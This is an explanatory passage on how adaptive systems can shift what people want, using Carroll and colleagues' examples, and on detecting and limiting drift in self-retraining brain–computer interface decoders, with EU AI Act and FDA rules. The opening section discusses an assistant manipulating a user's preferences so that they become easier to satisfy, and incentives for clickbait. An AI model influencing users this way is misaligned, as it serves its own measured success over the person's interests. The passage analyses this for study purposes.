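If a system changes what someone wants, whether it helped them may depend on whether it is judged by their earlier or later preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order some. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. If it had been soothing her worries about her health because that made her more satisfied, it would have partly caused her second request.

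Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a weakness in each:

| Whose evaluation the system goes by | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation can pay |
| The person's at the start | Early wishes can become locked in |
| What the person's would have been without the system | The system can't help them develop better preferences |
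| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| The person's at each moment, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait can still pay |
| One version of the person's, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version's, with none worse off than without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Following a person's original wishes can also change that person for the worse, even though it may sound like the safest approach. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant encourages him to write because he has this ambition. He comes to dislike being a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing him to write because it still follows his original wish.

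The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the numbers stay the same but the story changes. For instance, the recommender might be encouraging Bob to do physiotherapy, which he dreads at first and later values.

Many cases involving bodily signals are easier to judge. The stress tracker's wearer would object to the extra stress both before and after it happened. Someone who learns to aim a cursor differently wanted it to reach the target all along. Cases are harder when the system has also changed the judgement the person would use to evaluate it.

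Suppose a relaxation app keeps someone calm for a year by steering them away from demanding work. They are now content and no longer want the promotion they had hoped for. Their contentment matters, but it is weak evidence that the app did them good, because the app helped produce it. Their original ambition doesn't settle the question either, because people who never used the app also change their minds, often for good reasons. Comparing the user with similar people who didn't have the app could show how much of the change the app caused, but judging whether the change was good is a separate question.

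For implants, even that comparison can be a poor guide. Without his speech decoder, T15 would be largely cut off from conversation, which might shape his preferences. It would be odd to let those preferences overrule the ones he has while using the decoder. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what doing nothing means in practice.

Their strictest standard, that no version of the person should be worse off than without the system, may be easier to meet here, because T15 would probably want to be able to talk whatever else he came to want. A relaxation app is harder to justify, because a version of its user who still wanted the promotion could reasonably prefer never to have used the app.

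## How to detect drift from intent and limit it

People have to notice a change in a user before they can judge whether it was welcome, and a system's accuracy log often won't help them notice it. In *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) treat intention as a hidden variable that a system can only infer from noisy signals. They also hypothesise that feedback alters how the brain encodes later intentions. A test for drift from intent therefore needs a proxy for what the user wanted, and none of the available proxies captures this fully.

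### Short blocks with an announced target

The most direct test for drift reuses the calibration task. For a minute or two, the software shows the user a target and compares it with the decoder's output. For a cursor, a useful measure is the angle between the direction to the target and the direction the decoder produced. This angle is zero for perfect aim and averages 90° if the directions are random.

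The choice of measure affects how long the block has to be. Distinguishing a hit rate of 90% from one of 80% by two standard errors takes about 100 trials at each rate, or nearly seven minutes per block at four seconds per trial. Measuring the angle of each error detects a consistent rotation much sooner. If the direction of each movement scatters with a standard deviation of 10°, eight movements give the average rotation with a standard error of about 3.5°, so a rotation of 15° would stand out clearly. The software has to record whether each error was clockwise or anticlockwise, so that random errors cancel in the average and leave the rotation. It also has to keep these trials out of the training data until it has scored the decoder on them.

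Tests with announced targets don't measure how well the system works when users choose for themselves. T15's decoder, for example, looked better on prompted sentences than on his own. A user who has learned to aim 20° low to offset a biased decoder will pass the test. The blocks also take time, although a test of eight movements is far shorter than the daily recalibration that Schaeffer and Aksenova warn may be cumbersome in long-term use.

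### A frozen decoder alongside the current one

The software can also keep a frozen copy of an earlier decoder and feed it the same signals as the current one. Only the current decoder moves the cursor, while the software logs what the frozen copy would have done.

In the slipped-electrode example, suppose the announced target is 10 cm away and a frozen copy of the original decoder (D = 0.5) is available. After the slip, the frozen copy stops at 8 cm. Its settings haven't changed, so the 2 cm shortfall must come from a change in the signals. If the current decoder stops at 10 cm, retraining has corrected the slip, and if it stops at 7 cm, retraining has made the error worse. But if the user compensates for the slip by tensing 25% harder, both decoders stop at 10 cm because the recorded signal is the same as before the slip, and only the user knows that it takes more effort.

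In daily use, the system isn't told the user's target, so a disagreement between the two decoders shows that the decoder has changed but not which version is right. Still, a disagreement suggests a good time to ask the user.

The comparison is also unfair to the frozen decoder, because the user is reacting to the current one. *Tracking single units in chronic, large scale, neural recordings* cites Ganguly and Carmena's monkey experiments, among others, as evidence that repeated use of one decoder builds a stable pattern of brain activity that fits it. People may well develop such patterns too. Someone who aims 20° low to suit the current decoder would make an unbiased frozen decoder look 20° off. Comparing only the first fifth of a second of each movement, before the user can react to the cursor, removes mid-movement corrections but not the habit of aiming low. Letting the frozen decoder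 control the cursor for a few trials would be fairer, but the user might need time to readjust to it.

### Confirmation and undo

Users can say what they meant, as T15 does when he rates a sentence. An undo command provides similar evidence without making users answer a question after every action. Both methods work during ordinary use, unlike tests that tell users which target to aim for.

The undo rate can stay flat while errors rise. Suppose a user undoes 60% of wrong actions, and also 2% of correct ones because they change their mind. If 5% of actions are wrong, the user undoes 4.9% of all actions. Then suppose errors double to 10%, but the user has grown tired of correcting them and undoes only 30%. The undo rate falls to 4.8%, which looks like a slight improvement.

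Asking users about a random sample of actions gives an error estimate that doesn't depend on whether they bother to complain. It also takes much less time than asking about every action. At 56 words per minute, an eleven-word sentence takes about 12 seconds, so a three-second confirmation after every sentence would add 25% to the total time. Asking about one sentence in twenty would add just over 1%. A hundred answers, from 2,000 sentences, would be enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points.

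Even a short answer to a confirmation prompt can be hard work for someone with paralysis. It may require another cursor movement or attempted word, which the system also has to decode. If the decoder often mistakes "no" for "yes", confirmation adds wrong labels that look reliable. For example, when T6's click decoder became unreliable, a confirmation button would have become unreliable too.

### Monitoring the signals without labels

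If a user's signals change when control gets worse, a system can monitor those signals for problems without asking the user anything. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* (Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle in a score called MINDFUL, which measures how far the recent pattern of neural activity has moved from a pattern recorded when the decoder worked well.

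The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is calculated by dividing how common each possible pattern of activity is in the first recording by how common it is in the second, taking the natural logarithm of each ratio, and averaging the results over the first recording. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If a signal with a bell-shaped distribution keeps the same average, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is about 0.04 when the standard deviation grows by 20% and about 0.81 when it doubles.

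Pun and colleagues tested the score on recordings from T11 and T5, who had steered a cursor to announced targets with decoders that never changed, so any lasting loss of performance had to come from the signals. T11 had 15 sessions over 142 days. His angle error averaged 26.8° for the first three months and 88.4° after that, about what random directions would produce. T5 had six sessions over 28 days, and his error rose from 39.6° in the first three sessions to 58.8° in the last three.

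The researchers took the reference pattern from moments in the first session, or the first two for T5, when the cursor was heading within 4° of the target. They computed the score for every 60-second stretch of the recordings and compared it with the median angle error in the same stretch. The score and the error matched less closely over shorter stretches, partly because a user who happens to make several leftward movements in a row produces different signals from one who is moving right.

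When the score used only the neural signals, its correlation with error was 0.91 for T11 and 0.59 for T5. The correlations were highest, at 0.93 and 0.72, when the score also included the decoder's output. That version of the score accounts for about 86% of the variation in error for T11 and 52% for T5 (the squares of the correlations).

This is impressive for a measure that never uses the target. The score also followed changes in the neurons' preferred directions. Those directions had shifted, along with the strength of the neurons' responses, in 125 of T11's 151 directional signals and 71 of T5's 85. But the many data points are weaker evidence than they appear, because neighbouring stretches share 59 of their 60 seconds and much of the variation is between days, of which T5 had only six. Pun and colleagues also chose the reference and the stretch length using the same recordings on which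 they report the correlations.

For home use, each user would also need their own alarm level. In one version of the score, T11's values reached about 2.75 and T5's only about 0.9, so an alarm set at 1 would never have gone off for T5. It helps that 16 minutes of T11's ordinary computer use, including web browsing, also worked as a reference. The researchers still had to check the score against sessions with announced targets, because the true error is unknown during browsing.

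MINDFUL can miss a serious error. Suppose a user aims equally often in every direction, and the signals drift so that the activity that used to accompany "right" now accompanies "up", and so on around the circle. Every movement is then off by 90°, but each pattern of activity is as common as before, so the divergence is zero. Real drift rarely leaves every pattern equally common, which is probably why the score worked.

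Drift from intent caused by bad labels is harder to detect with MINDFUL. If the neural signals stay the same and retraining rotates the decoder's output by 45°, the score for those signals doesn't change. Including the decoder's output in the score helps only if the rotation changes how often the cursor goes in each direction. Pun and colleagues say it is still unclear how to apply the score to decoders that adapt. Methods that realign new signals with old ones often work by minimising the same divergence that MINDFUL measures, so a low score would partly reflect that minimisation.

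False alarms are also possible. Users who notice the cursor pulling to one side may push harder against it, briefly stop trying, or move with the pull, hoping the software will reset it. Pun and colleagues point out that such reactions can change the signals more than the original drift did. Lost data from a wireless transmitter also raised the score, which is useful for finding faults but is not a reason to retrain.

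### Which test finds which cause

The table assumes that the tester knows only the result of the test. "Decoder error" here means a fault that retraining introduced.

| Test | Signal drift | Decoder error | Change in the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced targets, current decoder only | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Can hide either of the other two |
| Announced targets, current and frozen decoders | The frozen decoder gets worse | Only the current decoder gets worse | Can look like signal drift or hide it |
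| Confirmation or undo | More corrections | More corrections | Can hide a rise in errors |
| MINDFUL | Score usually rises | Score may not change | Looks like signal drift |

Comparing current and frozen decoders on announced targets separates decoder error from signal drift and changes in the user, at least until the user adapts to the newer decoder. Nothing in the table reliably separates those last two causes from each other, so that takes evidence from outside the decoder. With an implant, a spike that keeps its shape probably still comes from the same neuron, so a change in when that neuron fires is more likely to come from the user. On the forearm, a force sensor could show that someone is tensing harder. Random probes of the decoder, which Waggoner proposed, are another option.

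Fu and colleagues suggest a controlled experiment that measures neural signals before and after training with feedback. One measure is the Fisher discriminant ratio, the squared distance between the average signals for two intentions divided by the sum of their variances. If "left" averages 10 and "right" averages 20, each with a standard deviation of 5, the ratio is 100/50, or 2. If practice raises the average for "right" to 25, the ratio rises to 4.5. The ratio doesn't depend on the decoder's weights, but better electrode contact would also raise it, so the experiment needs a comparison group that trains without the feedback. The ratio also wouldn't change if a user swapped the signals for "left" and "right".

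### How slow the learning loop should be

Limiting a system's learning can keep one bad update from doing much harm before a test catches it. The simplest limit is on how fast the system learns. Control engineers use the term "time-scale separation" for a controller that acts quickly while its settings change much more slowly.

In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) analyses a neural network that helps steer a machine while learning from the results. If the machine settles under every fixed setting of the network, and the slope of the loss never changes by more than L per unit of change in the settings, each update lowers the loss as long as the learning rate is below 2/L.

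Above that limit, each correction can overshoot by more than the last, as in the relaxation app.

Lippi tested the idea only in simulation, on an oscillator that roughly models one exoskeleton joint. The network first learned from small movements, which barely show that the joint behaves differently in large ones. It then had to assist with large movements. When the network's settings were frozen, the joint's motion diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The errors below come from the other 36.

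| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 0.204 |
| With a frozen network | 0.122 |
| With a network that kept learning, with a cap on each update | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learned too slowly | 0.71 |
| With a network that learned too fast, with no cap | 19.3 |

The fast network had a high learning rate and no cap, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rate alone mattered. The figure for slow learning is uncertain because its standard deviation between runs was about 3.7. Lippi concedes that L is impractical to calculate even for this one joint, so the cap was a substitute for the 2/L rule.

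In a companion paper, *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, Galatolo and Lippi (2026) prove that under certain conditions, the controller and the data it generates settle together if they start close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate.

These results support slow decoder learning only in a general way, because people don't settle quickly under each fixed decoder. They can re-aim within tens to hundreds of trials, but deeper learning takes days. An 18-second interval between decoder updates is longer than a single cursor correction but shorter than the time either kind of learning takes. Keeping the decoder slower than the user's learning could therefore mean leaving it unchanged for days. In Madduri's experiment with 14 people, the slower decoder helped,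 but both settings updated several times a minute.

A decoder can also settle on the wrong answer. If the software keeps mistaking a neighbouring target for the intended one, a decoder that adapts slowly will move towards the same wrong answer as one that adapts quickly, but the tests will have more time to detect the error.

Slow updates also prolong poor control. If each update removes a quarter of the remaining error, removing 90% of it takes nine updates. That is under three minutes at one update every 18 seconds, but nine days with daily updates. If the signals drift steadily, a slow decoder never catches up. Suppose the signals turn by 5° a day and the user doesn't correct the cursor's path. With daily updates that remove a quarter of the error, the error before each update approaches 20°, just below the 22.5° at which the software starts choosing the wrong target. If each update removes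 only a fifth, the error passes 22.5° on the eleventh day, and from then on retraining makes the error worse.

One compromise is to correct different parts of the decoder at different speeds. Wilson and colleagues note that neurons' baseline firing rates can change within minutes, while which intentions a neuron responds to often changes over days. Software could therefore correct for baseline changes often, with the precautions Jarosiewicz and colleagues took, and change the decoder's weights rarely. It could also wait until a test shows that an update is needed, and Pun and colleagues propose using MINDFUL for this.

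### Learning only from trusted data

Another way to limit drift is to retrain only on labels that the user has confirmed or the decoder is confident about. T15's longer training runs relied on confirmation, and Wilson and colleagues' software weighted its labels by confidence. Both approaches reduce the influence of wrong labels but also change which intentions the decoder learns from.

Suppose that out of 1,000 words, a user wants 950 common ones and 50 unusual ones, such as names and slang. A confidence filter keeps 80% of the common words and 10% of the unusual ones. The training data contain 760 common words and 5 unusual ones, so the unusual share falls from 5% to 0.7%. The next decoder is trained on fewer examples of unusual words and may be less confident about them, in which case the filter removes more. Some of the five may also be wrong, because a decoder can mistake an unfamiliar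 name for a familiar word with high confidence.

The system could ask the user about the words it would otherwise discard, but 235 questions are too many for someone who finds every answer tiring. If the system asks about a random fifth and counts each confirmed word five times, the user answers 47 questions, about nine of them on unusual words. This roughly restores the balance of the training data, although learning from nine examples is noisy. If the decoder was wrong, the user also has to supply the correct word, which takes longer than answering yes or no.

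Filtering training data by confidence makes the most sense when errors are random or the decoder covers only a few simple actions. When someone uses a speech decoder to talk about their own life, the filter may remove the words the decoder most needs to learn.

### Bounds, rollback and label records

A cap on each update, like Lippi's, limits how fast a decoder can change but not how far. A decoder that can turn by at most 2° per update can still turn by 45° in 23 updates. A cap on the total distance from the last decoder that passed a test with announced targets protects better. If that cap is 15°, bad labels can't add more than 15° of error before someone runs the test again. But if the signals really have drifted by 30°, the cap stops the decoder halfway, and the user has to compensate for the other 15°.

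Rollback means saving earlier decoders and reinstalling one if the current version performs worse. T15's system makes a similar comparison before it installs an update. The test labels have to come from outside the decoder, because a decoder can fit the labels it generated better while performing worse, as Luo and colleagues found with language models.

Old decoders go out of date, as T11's did after three months, but they can become useful again. T11 and T5 both briefly regained some control with their fixed decoders after their control had declined, so one bad day is a poor reason to delete a saved version. But reinstalling an old decoder doesn't restore the user's old habits. Someone who has spent a month adapting to the new version may find the old one worse at first, even if it was better when they last used it.

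If the bad labels remain in the stored data, the next round of training will repeat the mistake. Software can remove them only if it has recorded whether each label came from an announced target, the user's confirmation, a click, or a guess by the decoder or a language model. Recording which version of the decoder was running and how much an assistant contributed also helps. If version 12 turns out to be faulty, engineers can discard every label it inferred and keep those the user confirmed. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that designers should treat labels as choices made within an adaptive system instead of as fixed truth, and these records let designers see those choices.

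Users can also check the guesses against the records. If a user reviews 50 randomly chosen guesses and finds five wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 percentage points. But this requires storing the brain recordings together with what the person was saying or doing, which creates a privacy risk. Deleting this data sooner reduces the risk but makes faults harder to trace.

### What the rules require

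Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act covers these loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later input, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such feedback loop with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't list those measures, but it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and rollback seems to qualify.

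*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. That description fits a decoder trained on its own wrong guesses well. Whether it fits the stress tracker that raised its wearer's stress is less clear, because the tracker's scores ended up exactly right. A company could argue that the scores weren't biased, even though they had caused the stress they measured.

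The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and according to the National Law Review it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the new dates. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by existing product-safety law, including medical device law.

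Even then, the rule may not apply to every device. The Commission can limit Article 15 where medical-device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The rules generally apply to high-risk systems already on sale at their start date only if the design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as such a change. It might not, because the Act's separate definition of a "substantial modification" excludes changes the developer planned in the original assessment.

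Providers must also monitor their products after sale. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives the risks from systems that continue to learn as one reason. The tests described above would provide the kind of evidence this monitoring needs.

A stress tracker could be high-risk without being a medical device, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which include physiological characteristics. Meta's wristband probably falls outside this definition unless it is also used to infer emotions, because a recital excludes the mere detection of gestures. Read literally and without that recital, the definition could cover a wristband that infers which gesture its wearer intends.

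Manufacturers normally need new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise planned changes to an AI-enabled device in advance. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, and the plans are optional. Nobody could review each new version of a decoder that retrains every few minutes, so a plan for one would have to rely on automatic tests and limits like those above.

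| System | Article 15's rule on feedback loops | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or cursor implant that retrains itself, once on sale | Probably, from August 2028 | Available to the manufacturer |
| Adaptive brain stimulator whose thresholds clinicians set | Probably not, because it doesn't keep learning | Only for parts that use AI |
| Stress tracker or video feed that infers emotions and keeps learning | Probably, from December 2027 | Only if it is a medical device |
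| Wristband that only detects gestures | Probably not | Only if it is a medical device |
| Experimental system used only for research | No | Not before the manufacturer seeks approval for sale |

The AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which for now include T15's implant. Other rules on clinical trials and research ethics protect people like him.

UNESCO's member states adopted a much broader recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It addresses mental privacy, freedom of thought and informed consent, and covers consumer products as well as implants. Its aims would cover all the systems in the table that record neural signals. But it isn't legally binding and sets no test that a retrained decoder must pass, so its effect will depend on the laws each country writes.
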